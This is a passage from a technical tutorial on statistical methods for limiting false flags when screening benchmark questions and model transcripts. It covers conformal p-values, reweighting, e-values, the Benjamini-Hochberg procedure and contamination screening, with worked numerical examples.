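The browser setting had 23 clean cases, too few to set any cut-off, because a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29 and a 5% limit requires 59. A monitor without a cut-off never raises a false alarm, and Gao rightly does not count that as a success. A budget of 5 expected false flags on 10,000 items also requires a limit of 0.05%, which is at least 100 times stricter than either of these.

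### Reweighting the calibration items

When the calibration set has the wrong mix of items, the evaluator can give more weight to the kinds it contains too rarely. An item's weight is the frequency of such items among the clean items being screened, divided by their frequency among clean calibration items. Statisticians call this a density ratio. The p-value of a new item with score s becomes

p = (w + total weight of calibration items scoring at or above s) / (w + total weight of all calibration items)

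where w is the new item's own weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The proof changes in one place. Without a shift, each of the n + 1 items is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, and independent draws, the probability is proportional to the item's weight. The items with p-values at or below a hold at most a share a of the total weight, so a clean new item is among them with probability at most a.

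Reweighting adds no information about item types that are rare in the calibration set. Suppose 99 of 9,999 calibration items are biology questions, while half of the benchmark is biology. Each biology question then gets a weight of about 50, and every other item a weight of about 0.5. Even a new biology question that scores higher than every calibration item has a p-value of 0.005, because its own weight is 0.5% of the total, so a screen run at a level of 0.0001 can never flag a biology question. If the calibration set contained no biology questions, no weights could correct for the difference.

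The evaluator also needs the right weights. If only the mix of subjects differs, counting the items in each subject gives a good approximation. Otherwise the evaluator can train a classifier to tell calibration items from screened ones and convert its probabilities into density ratios. Any error in the weights carries over to the bound. If the estimated weights are half the true ones for the kinds of clean item that score highest, the number of false flags can roughly double.

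### Checking the rate on fresh items

A simple check is to have people label a fresh random sample from the new batch and count how many clean items the screen flags. Even a small sample can expose a large failure. If the screen flags 37% of clean items, a sample of ten clean items will contain at least one false flag 99% of the time. But the sample can't confirm a very low rate. If the screen flags none of 300 clean items, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean close to 100 false flags in 10,000 clean items.

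Counting the total number of flags is an easier way to spot a calibration problem. If a screen with a budget of 5 expected false flags flags 600 of 10,000 items, either there are about 600 targets or the calibration has failed. Reading 20 randomly chosen flagged items will usually show which, because nearly all of them should be targets if the calibration is sound.

### Controlling the count in whole batches

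Sometimes the mix of items changes from one batch to the next, but the batches come from a stable process. For example, a benchmark developer might receive 100 new questions a week from a changing group of contributors. Conformal risk control then treats the whole batch as the unit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to limit the probability of a false alarm, and the same rule works for the number of false alarms.

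Let Lᵢ(c) be the number of false flags in past batch i at cut-off c, and let B be the largest number that any batch could produce. With n past batches, the evaluator chooses the lowest cut-off for which

(L₁(c) + … + Lₙ(c) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ γ

With 99 past batches of 100 items and γ = 2, the total number of past false flags plus 100 must not exceed 2 × 100 = 200. The evaluator therefore chooses the lowest cut-off that gives at most 100 false flags across the 99 batches.

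The proof that this works pools the new batch with the 99 old ones. Let c* be the lowest cut-off that gives at most 200 false flags across all 100 batches. If the batches are exchangeable, each has the same expected number of false flags at c*, so the expected number in the new batch is at most 200/100 = 2. The evaluator doesn't know c*, but the chosen cut-off is at least as high, because it gives at most 100 false flags in the old batches and the new batch can add at most 100 more. A higher cut-off never produces more false flags, so the expected number in the new batch at the chosen cut-off is also at most 2.

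The evaluator can set the cut-off without labelling all 9,900 past items. They rank the items by score, read from the top until they reach the 101st clean item, and use that item's score as the cut-off. If 1% of the items are targets and most of them score high, the evaluator has to read about 200 items.

The rule makes no assumption about the items within a batch, which may be near-copies or all on one subject, but it is stricter as a result. If the individual items were exchangeable, the ordinary conformal rule would allow nearly 200 false flags in the past batches instead of 100. The other half of the budget is a reserve in case every item in the new batch is a false flag. If the evaluator flags at most the 20 highest-scoring items in any batch, the reserve, B, falls to 20 and the past batches may contain 180 false flags. More past batches also help. With fewer than 49 past batches and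 no cap on flags, the rule cannot flag anything.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, treating each complete solution or conversation as one unit. The average false-alarm rate stayed within the target in every experiment. However, the calibration and test data came from the same collections, so the experiments do not test whether the rule works under a shift.

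The bound also holds only on average across batches. If every fiftieth batch consists entirely of biology questions, a budget of 2 permits 100 false flags in each of those batches and none in the others. An evaluator who knows that the next batch is all biology cannot treat it as exchangeable with all past batches, and has to calibrate on past biology batches alone. Without a cap on flags, this calibration requires at least 49 biology batches, which would take about 2,450 batches to collect.

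## Choosing a screen or cut-off after seeing the scores

The cut-offs so far assume that the evaluator chose a single screen before scoring the batch. An evaluator with three judge models and several versions of the prompt may instead run every combination on the new items and keep the one with the most promising list of flags. The budget is then no longer guaranteed to hold for that list, even if each combination meets it separately. The proof adds up each clean item's chance of being flagged under a fixed rule, but here the choice of rule depends on which clean items happened to score high.

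Suppose ten screens are run on the same batch of 10,000 clean items, and their numbers of false flags are independent and Poisson-distributed with a mean of 1. An evaluator who keeps the screen with the most flags gets 2.7 false flags on average. That screen is no worse than the others and will average 1 again on the next such batch. The excess comes from choosing the screen and counting its flags on the same items.

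Conformal cut-offs make this worse. If each of the ten cut-offs is the highest score among 9,999 clean items, the evaluator tends to pick a screen whose cut-off came out too low, and the average number of false flags rises to 3.7. Part of this excess persists in later batches, which will average about 2.4 false flags if the evaluator keeps the same screen and cut-off.

In *Optimized Conformal Selection*, Bai and Jin (2024) tried the same shortcut on the related problem of selecting items with high values that have not yet been measured, such as promising drug molecules. Keeping the score that selected the most items led to what they call a "drastic violation" of the false discovery rate limit. They explain that this choice treats calibration items and new items differently, so the scores of the two groups are no longer exchangeable.

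Choosing a screen after seeing the scores inflates the expected number of false flags less when one screen is clearly better. If one screen catches 80 targets and the other nine catch about 40 each, the evaluator will choose the first because it catches more targets, and its expected number of false flags stays close to 1. The inflation is greatest when the screens are about equally good, which is also when the evaluator gains least by choosing.

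### Dividing the budget among the candidates

A simple repair is to list the K candidate screens in advance and give each a budget of γ/K. Whichever screen the evaluator keeps, its false flags cannot outnumber those of all the screens together, so

E[V of the chosen screen] ≤ E[V₁ + … + V_K] ≤ K × γ/K = γ

This holds however the evaluator chooses, even if they choose after reading every flagged item. The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to γ, so a favourite screen can have half of γ.

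In the example with ten independent screens, a budget of 0.1 each reduces the average number of false flags from the chosen screen to 0.68, which is stricter than necessary. But without independence, nobody can improve on the rule. Suppose that in each of ten batches, a different one of the ten screens raises ten false flags and the others raise none. Each screen averages one false flag per batch, but an evaluator who always keeps the longest list gets ten in every batch.

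Since the proof bounds the sum, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one screen. Flagging every item that any of the K screens flags stays within the same budget and catches at least as many targets as the best single screen. The reason to keep only one list is to save reading time.

The evaluator doesn't need to divide the false-flag budget among different cut-offs on the same screen, because items above a high cut-off are also above a lower one. If they set a cut-off with a budget of 5 and find 300 flagged items, they can raise the cut-off until 50 are left, and the expected number of false flags is still at most 5. If they instead lower the cut-off because the list looks short, the expected number may exceed 5.

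The candidate screens must exist before anyone looks at the batch. If an evaluator reads the first list of flags and then rewrites the judge's prompt, the new screen depends on those transcripts, and counting it as candidate K + 1 doesn't make its p-values valid. Revising the prompt using old transcripts from outside the batch is safer.

Dividing the budget also requires many more clean items. The conformal rule needs at least Km/γ − 1 of them. With K = 10 candidates, m = 10,000 items and a budget of γ = 5, that is 19,999 clean items, compared with 1,999 if the budget is not divided.

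### Choosing on separate data

The evaluator doesn't have to divide the budget among the screens if one set of items is used to choose the screen and another to set its cut-off. Suppose there are 9,999 known clean items and ten candidate screens. The evaluator uses 2,000 of the clean items to set a provisional cut-off for each screen, then chooses the screen that catches the most known targets. The remaining 7,999 clean items set that screen's final cut-off. With γ = 5, the cut-off is the fourth-highest of their scores, and the bound on 10,000 items is 4 × 10,000/8,000 = 5, the full budget. Dividing the budget would have given each screen 0.5, and none could have flagged anything, even with all 9,999 clean items.

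A poor choice of screen now leads to missed targets, not extra false flags, because the final 7,999 items played no part in the choice. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) goes further, using one sample to set provisional cut-offs, a second to compare the candidates, and a third for the final calibration. But each item used for choosing leaves one fewer for setting the cut-off. *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025) makes this criticism of AdaDetect, which splits the clean items into three parts, and warns that the extra split may make targets harder to detect.

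Some methods safely reuse the calibration items to choose a screen. The exchangeability proof only requires that shuffling a new item among the calibration items would not change which screen is chosen. Bai and Jin make this choice separately for each new item, so different items may get different screens. They designed the method to limit the false discovery rate, but it also works with the Bonferroni rule, which requires only valid p-values. Choosing among screens that are already trained requires no retraining. If the evaluator also wants to train the screens on all the data, the most thorough version retrains every candidate once for each calibration item and each new item.

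### Learn then Test

A screen may have several settings, such as one cut-off for a classifier's score and another for a judge's rating. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to check a whole list of settings on calibration data and then choose freely among those that pass. For a false-positive rate, it works as follows:

1. List the settings, and choose a limit α on the rate and a probability of failure δ.
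2. For each setting, count how many of the n clean calibration items it flags. Calculate the probability of flagging that many or fewer if the true rate were α. This is a p-value for the hypothesis that the setting's rate is above α.
3. Keep settings with small p-values, using a rule that has at most a probability δ of keeping any setting whose rate is above α.

The Bonferroni rule is enough for step 3. With N settings, it keeps those with p-values at or below δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing often keeps more. The evaluator orders the settings without looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to most lenient, and tests each at level δ until one fails. This needs no correction for the number of settings, because an unsafe setting can be kept only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

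For the cut-offs of a single screen, this procedure amounts to the Neyman-Pearson rule. It is more useful with several screens. An evaluator with ten screens can run a separate sequence for each at level δ/10, which divides the allowed probability of failure instead of the budget. Certifying a rate of 0.0001 with 95% confidence then requires 29,956 clean items for one screen and 52,981 for ten, which is less than twice as many. Dividing the budget among ten screens would multiply the minimum by ten.

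Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a version of the method on an image classifier that also had to reject pictures unlike its training data. They used 8,000 calibration images to search about a million pairs of settings, aiming to reject at most 5% of ordinary pictures and to meet a second limit on the classifier's errors, with δ = 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the procedure broke a limit about 10% of the time, as intended, and rejected more than 99% of the pictures unlike the training data. The ordinary pictures used for calibration and testing came from the same distribution.

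Like the Neyman-Pearson rule, Learn then Test gives no guarantee for a fraction δ of calibration sets. With 10,000 clean items, α = 0.0001 and δ = 5%, the guarantee alone allows an expected count of up to about 501 when averaged over calibration sets, because the screen might flag everything for one set in twenty. A bound on this average can still leave some calibration sets with a high expected count. If the average is at most 1, Markov's inequality allows an expected count of 20 for one set in twenty.

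Schirmer and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on their language-model monitors. The cut-off that controlled the average caught more wrong solutions to mathematics problems than the one whose guarantee held with high probability. They suggest the stricter, high-probability guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration items.

Learn then Test lets the evaluator choose freely among the settings it certifies, but its guarantee doesn't cover a choice based on the batch's own scores. Suppose all ten screens have a true false-flag rate of 0.0001, so Learn then Test is right to certify them. If the evaluator runs them all on 10,000 new clean items and keeps the one with the most flags, the average is again 2.7 false flags. The evaluator has to choose among the certified settings before scoring the batch or divide the budget.

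### E-values

An e-value is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 for a clean item. Large e-values are suspicious, unlike p-values, where small ones are. By Markov's inequality, a clean item's e-value reaches m/γ with probability at most γ/m, so if the evaluator flags every item with an e-value of at least m/γ,

E[V] ≤ m₀ × γ/m ≤ γ

For 10,000 items and a budget of 5, the threshold is 2,000.

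Clean calibration items can supply e-values as well as p-values. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe a construction that gives an item zero if its score is below some threshold T, and otherwise gives it

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of calibration scores at or above T)

If 4 of 9,999 calibration items reach T, a new item that reaches it gets an e-value of 10,000/5 = 2,000. Suppose T is fixed and all n + 1 items are given e-values in this way. The items that reach T split a total of n + 1 equally, so the average over all the items is 1, or 0 if none reaches T. A clean new item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 items, so its e-value is at most 1 on average.

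The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however the screens depend on one another, because the average of quantities with means of at most 1 also has a mean of at most 1. Averaging p-values does not always give a valid p-value. An evaluator with ten screens can therefore average the ten e-values for each item and flag the item if the result reaches 2,000. One screen with an e-value of 20,000 is enough to reach this, and 20,000 is also the cut-off each screen would have if the budget were divided among them. Four screens with e-values of 5,000 are also enough, so averaging flags some items that no single screen would flag if the budget were divided.

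The drawback is that a good all-purpose e-value is hard to find. One standard conversion turns a p-value p into 1/(2√p), which reaches 2,000 only when p falls to about 0.00000006, while the Bonferroni rule flags the item at 0.0005. The conformal construction avoids this loss by using a single threshold T, so it treats an item just above T the same as one far above it.

In return, e-values allow the evaluator to change the budget after seeing the data. Let G be the budget they finally choose. Every false flag has an e-value of at least m/G, so V is at most G/m times the sum of the clean items' e-values. Dividing by G and taking averages gives

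E[V/G] ≤ 1

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) proves the underlying inequality for a single e-value and a data-dependent threshold. The e-values must not depend on G. The evaluator might plan a budget of 5, find almost no items with e-values above 2,000 but thirty with e-values above 500, and raise the budget to 20.

The guarantee limits only the average of V/G, the ratio of false flags to the budget, so the average number of false flags can exceed 20 in the batches where the evaluator chose a budget of 20. Suppose the evaluator raises the budget to 20 in one batch out of twenty, and those batches contain 400 false flags each while the others contain none. The average ratio is then 400/20 × 1/20 = 1, and the guarantee holds.

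Lee and colleagues also use e-values to let the data pick a different detector for each new item, and they apply the method to ordinary and malicious prompts. They found that p-values chosen in the same way could push the false discovery rate above its limit, because the choice makes the p-values depend on each other in complicated ways. The bound on the expected count still holds under this dependence, since it needs only valid p-values.

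### One guarantee for many lists of flags

Two groups of statisticians worked out in 2025 how far this freedom goes, and they have since merged their papers. The result, by Xu, Solari and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, is called the e-closure principle. It assigns an e-value to every possible set of clean items, not to every item. For a set S, the e-value e(S) must average at most 1 if S is exactly the set of clean items. A list of flags R passes if, for every possible S,

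number of items in both R and S ≤ γ × e(S)

One of the sets S is the true set of clean items, although nobody knows which. For that set, the left-hand side is V, the number of false flags in R, so no passing list can contain more than γ × e(S) false flags. The average of e(S) is at most 1, so even the passing list with the most false flags has at most γ of them on average. The evaluator can therefore look at all the data and choose any passing list, for any reason, while keeping the expected number of false flags at or below γ.

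Dividing the budget is a special case. If K screens each run with a budget of γ/K, and e(S) is the total number of times they flag items in S, divided by γ, then all K lists pass, and so does the combined list. Xu and colleagues prove that every method that limits an expected loss, for one list or for many, fits the same scheme with some choice of e-values. The search for a better rule for choosing among lists can therefore be limited to finding better e-values.

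For example, e(S) can be the average e-value of the items in S. Take 100 items and γ = 1, where 79 items have an e-value of 1,000, one doubtful item has 30, and the other 20 have zero. The simple threshold of m/γ = 100 flags the 79 items. The closure principle also allows the list of 80 that includes the doubtful item. The requirement is hardest to meet for the set containing the doubtful item and the 20 items with zero. The average for that set is 30/21, or about 1.4, which is above the required 1, since the set shares one item with the list. The doubtful item needs less evidence here because most of the items are obvious targets, so few can be clean.

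The gain is small when targets are rare, as is the gain from knowing m₀. In the running example with γ = 5, the smallest e-value on a list of 100 could fall only from 2,000 to about 1,980.

The evaluator can also choose the error measure after seeing the scores. With e-values that don't depend on the budget, the evaluator might report a long list with at most five expected false flags, or a short one with at most a 5% chance of any false flag. The short list is a better basis for accusing a model of cheating. The guarantee is again an average over the choices, so it doesn't hold separately for the times the evaluator reports the short list. Under the simple threshold, an item needs an e-value of 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 to make the short list. A conformal e-value computed from n clean items can't exceed n + 1, so the evaluator would need at least 199,999 clean items.

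### Screening the same benchmark at every release

Many evaluators will screen a benchmark again whenever a new model comes out. If the screen uses only the questions, it will usually flag the same ones each time. If it uses transcripts or the pattern of correct answers, each release brings new data and new chances for false flags. The expected counts add up, so twelve rounds with γ = 1 allow twelve false flags on average, however similar the rounds are.

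The total number of false flags across releases matters if the developer permanently deletes flagged questions. At one false flag per release, the benchmark may have lost sixty sound questions after sixty releases. If a reviewer checks the flags instead, and has time for one false flag per release, it is enough to limit the number in each release.

To limit the total without knowing how many rounds there will be, the evaluator can use budgets that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Tian and Ramdas (2020), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use such a sequence in their simulations. It gives round i a share of 6/(π²i²), and these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many rounds. They note that the plain version of this method, called alpha-spending, limits the expected number of errors as well as the chance of any error, whatever the dependence between tests. With a total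 of γ = 5 and 10,000 items per round, the budgets are:

| Round | Budget | Clean items the conformal rule needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 13,200 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 29,600 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 118,000 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 474,000 |

The first twelve rounds use 4.76 of the 5, but few evaluators could flag anything after the second or third round. If the evaluator knows there will be twelve releases, an equal share of 5/12 each is more practical, because 23,999 clean items are then enough for every round.

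Tian and Ramdas also describe a version that reuses a test's level in later tests if the test led to a flag. This version still limits the chance of any false flag, but it can exceed a limit on the expected number because, as with Holm's procedure, the evaluator uses the same level twice after a false flag. In their simulations, reusing levels gained almost nothing when the real effects were spread evenly over time.

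The evaluator should also fix the sequence of budgets before the first round. Suppose some clean questions score just below the cut-off in round 1, and the evaluator then assigns most of the remaining budget to them in round 2. Those questions will probably score high again, so their chance of a false flag is far above the level the evaluator set for them.

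## Bounding the number or the share of false flags

A limit on the expected number of false flags does not depend on how many targets the screen finds. Five false flags matter little in a list of 500 flagged items but make up most of a list of eight. An evaluator who cares about the share of flags that are wrong can instead limit the false discovery rate, usually with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

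### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The evaluator chooses q, the highest acceptable false discovery rate, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The p-value at rank r has a threshold of qr/m. The evaluator finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, then flags that item and every item ranked before it. With ten items and q = 10%, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01:

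| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so the procedure flags five items, including the fourth, which misses its own threshold. Holm's procedure would have stopped at the first failure.

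With a budget of γ = 0.1, the Bonferroni cut-off γ/m is 0.01 and the rule flags two of these items. With γ = 0.5 it flags the same five as Benjamini-Hochberg, and with γ = 1 the cut-off is 0.1 and it flags six. In general, when the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags R items, its cut-off is qR/m, which is the Bonferroni cut-off for a budget of qR, so it acts as a Bonferroni rule whose budget grows with the number of flags. In the running example of 10,000 items, suppose 80 of the 100 targets have p-values small enough to pass. At q = 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg then flags about 89 items, nine of them false, as the Bonferroni rule would with a budget of 8.9.

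*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which trains language models to flatter users less, applies the procedure to all 166 of its statistical tests at q = 5%. It keeps 77 results, at a cut-off of 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232. A Bonferroni budget of 3.85 would have kept the same 77. But 3.85 does not bound the expected number of false results, because that budget depends on the data.

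### The dependence condition

To see why the procedure works, take one clean item i, and let Rᵢ be the number of flags the procedure would raise if item i's p-value were zero. If the procedure flags item i anyway, setting its p-value to zero changes nothing, so R = Rᵢ. Item i therefore adds 1/Rᵢ to the share of false flags when its p-value is at or below qRᵢ/m, and nothing otherwise. If the p-values are independent, Rᵢ carries no information about item i's own p-value, so the average contribution is at most

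(qRᵢ/m) × (1/Rᵢ) = q/m

Adding up the m₀ clean items gives a false discovery rate of at most qm₀/m, which is at most q.

The Bonferroni proof doesn't require independent p-values because its cut-off is constant, but here the cut-off depends on the other items. If a clean item tends to get a small p-value when few other items are flagged, its false flag makes up a large part of a short list, and the expected share of false flags can exceed q.

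Positive regression dependence on the clean items rules this out. Roughly, it means that a high p-value for one clean item makes high p-values elsewhere more likely. To define it exactly, call a set of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of the set. For every clean item i and every increasing set, the probability that the list of p-values falls in the set, given pᵢ, must not go down as pᵢ goes up.

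Conformal p-values from one shared calibration set meet this condition. High calibration scores raise every p-value in the batch, so when one clean item has a high p-value, the others are more likely to be high too. Bates and colleagues prove that the condition holds for continuous scores when the clean items are independent of one another and of the calibration data. The false discovery rate is then at most qm₀/m, but, like the bound on the count, this holds only on average over calibration sets.

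When m₀ is smaller than m, the procedure is stricter than it needs to be, and Bates and colleagues also show that the evaluator can safely correct for some of this. John Storey's correction estimates the fraction of clean items from the large p-values, which mostly belong to clean items. In the table, two of the ten p-values exceed 0.5. The estimate is (1 + 2)/(10 × 0.5) = 0.6, so the evaluator can run the procedure at 10%/0.6, or about 17%, and flag six items instead of five. The correction is safe for conformal p-values, though it can fail for other positively dependent ones.

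If nothing is known about the dependence, a safe version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 items. E-values that don't depend on the budget G avoid this penalty because they keep the average of V/G at or below 1, even if the evaluator chooses G after seeing the data. Choosing G = qR therefore keeps the average of V/R at or below q. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses this e-value version with q = 10% for agents that search for unexpected behaviours in language models.

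Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, prove the limit under a different condition, for a method that lists documents a model was probably trained on. They assume that the calibration scores and the clean scores in the batch are exchangeable given the targets' scores. Clean items may therefore depend on each other, for example if the calibration items and the batch's clean items are drawn at random from one pool that contains near-copies.

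Niu and colleagues also calculate how much error rates can rise when this condition fails. Suppose the true joint distribution of the scores gives every event a probability within δ of what an exchangeable distribution would give. The limit on the false discovery rate then rises by at most δ. Each clean item's chance of a false flag also rises by at most δ, but those increases add up across items. With δ = 0.01 and 9,900 clean items, the expected share can rise by one percentage point and the expected count by 99. The count is more sensitive because a screen that flags everything 1% of the time adds thousands of false flags when it does so, while the share can never exceed 1. Even the limit on the share can become uninformative, because δ covers all the scores at once, and small shifts in thousands of items can push it close to 1.

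### Neither measure limits the other

At the same 10% false discovery rate, a screen that finds 90 targets raises about 10 false flags, and one that finds 900 raises about 100. If each false flag takes ten minutes to read, reading them all takes under two hours in the first case and nearly 17 hours in the second.

A limit on the expected number of false flags likewise does little to limit their share. If γ = 1 and the screen finds a single target, it also raises one false flag on average, so about half the flags may be wrong. (If the errors are independent, the false discovery rate is lower, at 37%, because batches with no false flags count as zero.) If the batch contains no targets, every flag is wrong, and independent errors produce at least one flag in 63% of such batches. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% would flag anything in at most 10% of them, because when every item is clean,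 the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false flag.

When a batch contains near-copies, bounding the share of false flags can allow a thousand times as many expected false flags as bounding their number. Suppose 10,000 clean transcripts are so alike that they all get the same p-value. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% flags the whole batch whenever that p-value is at most 0.1, which happens one time in ten. The false discovery rate is at its 10% target, but the expected number of false flags is 1,000. The Bonferroni rule with γ = 1 flags the whole batch one time in 10,000, so the expected number is 1.

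Limiting the share of false flags also means that finding easy targets in one subject allows more false flags in others. Suppose a faulty template has produced 900 broken mathematics questions, which the screen finds easily. At a 10% limit, the procedure then allows about 100 false flags, and all of them could be history questions, where there are only five targets. The evaluator can prevent this by running the procedure separately for each subject, but short lists have stricter cut-offs. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* instead treats its 166 tests as one family, since the false discovery rate describes the entire set of comparisons it reports. This is reasonable for a reader who judges the results as a whole, but it gives no assurance about any single table.

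The measures also need different amounts of calibration data. With n clean items, the smallest conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a list of R flags requires n to be at least m/(qR) − 1. For 10,000 items and q = 10%, a list of 100 flags needs 999 clean items, while a list of one flag needs 99,999. With a budget of γ = 1, the evaluator needs 9,999 clean items for a list of any length. A limit on the share therefore requires fewer clean items when targets are plentiful and many more when they are rare.

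### A comparison at matched error levels

Benjamini-Hochberg is known for finding more real effects than Bonferroni, but most comparisons of the two also change how strict the rules are. For example, *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits how combinations of personal attributes change a language model's answers, tests its methods on data with planted effects. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of these effects than Bonferroni, but with much lower precision. Bonferroni was limiting the chance of any false flag and Benjamini-Hochberg the share of flags that were false, so the result reflects the difference in strictness as much as the difference in rules.

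Gordon and colleagues removed this difference in a simulation. They generated 500 pairs of samples, each sample with 43 observations of 1,255 variables representing gene activity. The two samples differed on average by one standard deviation in 125 of the variables and had no real difference in the other 1,130. In one version the variables were independent, and in the other every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.4. They calculated the p-values with a t-test on each variable.

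To make the comparison fair, they tried 280 settings of each rule and paired those that produced the same actual false discovery rate. They then ran the paired settings on 500 fresh pairs of samples. On average, both rules found the same number of real effects. The number of real effects found and the total number of flags both varied less between repetitions under the count rule. Correlation made the spread about five times as large under either rule.

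At a matched false discovery rate of about 4%, the number of flags compared as follows:

| | Independent variables | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of flags | 425 | 331 |
| More flags under the count rule | 34 | 145 |
| More flags under Benjamini-Hochberg | 41 | 24 |

With correlated variables, the count rule usually gave the longer list when the two differed, but Benjamini-Hochberg sometimes gave a much longer one. The count rule uses the same cut-off in every batch, while the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off becomes more lenient as the list grows. When many p-values in a batch happen to be small, the more lenient cut-off adds further flags.

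The simulation is good evidence that Bonferroni isn't inherently weak, since it found as many real effects as the competing procedure when their error levels matched. Its advantage in stability looks modest, since the lists had the same length in 85% of repetitions with independent variables and 66% with correlated ones. Gordon and colleagues could match the settings only because they knew which effects were real. An evaluator has to fix either γ or q without knowing the number of targets, and a wrong guess will matter more than the difference in stability. Gordon and colleagues also point out that q needs no adjustment when the number of tests changes, while γ is a number of items and only makes sense to someone who knows how many errors they can tolerate.

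### Keeping a benchmark free of contamination

The share is the natural measure when screening benchmark questions for contamination. If a model has seen a question in training, its answer may come from memory. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, select questions that none of several models has seen, so that all the models can take the same test. Their screen flags questions to keep rather than remove, so a false flag is a contaminated question that is kept. The method limits the expected share of contaminated questions among those kept.

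Suppose a model answers 60% of unseen questions and all contaminated questions correctly. If 10% of the questions are contaminated, its score is 0.9 × 60 + 10 = 64%. The distortion depends on the share of contaminated questions, so it is four points whether the benchmark has 100 questions or 10,000. A limit on the number of contaminated questions would have to change with the size of the benchmark to allow the same distortion.

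The calibration set consists of questions known to be in every model's training data. For each model, a question's p-value is small if it is less familiar to the model than almost all of the calibration questions. The method then takes the question's largest p-value across the models. This is valid because a contaminated question was in at least one model's training data, that model's p-value is valid, and the largest p-value can't be smaller than that one.

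When questions are selected separately for each model, combining the lists may exceed the limit on the contaminated share even if each list meets it. Liu and colleagues tested two of these simpler combinations on synthetic data with four models and a target of 10%. Keeping every question selected for at least one model gave a contaminated share of 76%. Keeping only questions selected for all four gave 37%, because discarding questions changes the total used to calculate the share.

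Applying Benjamini-Hochberg to the largest p-values limits the share of false flags, but it is very conservative. If 16 models give independent p-values to a question they have all seen, the largest falls below 0.1 only when all 16 do, which has probability 0.1¹⁶. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the distribution of the largest p-value for contaminated questions from the upper end of the observed values, where most questions should be contaminated, and rescale the p-values to match. They tested this on ArXivTection, a collection of passages from scientific papers, with 16 fine-tuned copies of each of three models and a 10% target. With one standard familiarity score, the share of uncontaminated items kept rose from 9% to 45% for Pythia-6.9B, from 72% to 84% for LLaMA-7B and from 87% to 94% for GPT-NeoX-20B.

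The contaminated share stayed at or below the target in these tests. However, the guarantee for the rescaled version holds only as the number of items grows without limit, and it assumes that contaminated items dominate the upper end. The cautious version has a guarantee for any number of items. Neither guarantee covers paraphrases or translations of training data. The kept questions may be unrepresentative, since a method that discards half of the uncontaminated ones will tend to keep those with the most unusual wording.

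About a hundred calibration items were enough, and doubling that number raised the share of uncontaminated items kept by less than two percentage points. The screens discussed earlier needed thousands because they looked for a few targets among many clean items. This procedure keeps a large part of the collection, so its cut-off is lenient. If it keeps half of the items at q = 10%, the cut-off is 0.05, which 19 calibration items are enough to reach.

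### Ranking questions for experts

Most researchers who look for faulty benchmark questions set no limit on false flags. They rank the questions, and experts review the highest-ranked ones first. Truong and colleagues had experts read fifty questions per benchmark and reported precision, the share of the fifty that were faulty. The Stanford AI Lab explains in its summary of the work that this measure suits reviewers who have time for only a limited number of questions.

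When the list of flagged questions is fixed at fifty, the number of false flags determines their share, and vice versa. The fixed length also limits how much time reviewers can waste, however badly the screen performs. But they don't know in advance how many of the fifty flags will be false, and they have no reason to stop at fifty.

A list of fifty questions is a much looser cut-off on a small benchmark than on a large one. The benchmarks range from 252 questions in the clinical knowledge part of MMLU to 5,693 in AIR-Bench, which tests whether models comply with safety policies, so fifty questions are 20% of the smallest and less than 1% of the largest. Precision also depends on how many questions are faulty. On GSM8K, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, so a random fifty would contain about four of them. Under the broader definition, which also counts grading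 problems, about 30% may be invalid, so a random fifty might contain 15. A precision of 30% would therefore be well above chance under the narrow definition but no better than chance under the broad one.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* also ranks questions, using a score called the signed isotonic R². The score for a pair of questions is based on the rising step function that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other. R² is the fraction of the variation this function explains, and the sign is negative if models that do well on one question tend to do badly on the other. A question is suspect if its average score across all its pairs is low.

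It reports ranking accuracy (AUC), the probability that a random faulty question ranks as more suspect than a random sound one. The table compares it with the average correlation that Truong and colleagues used.

| Questions | Signed isotonic R² | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Two tests taken by people | 0.983 | 0.896 |

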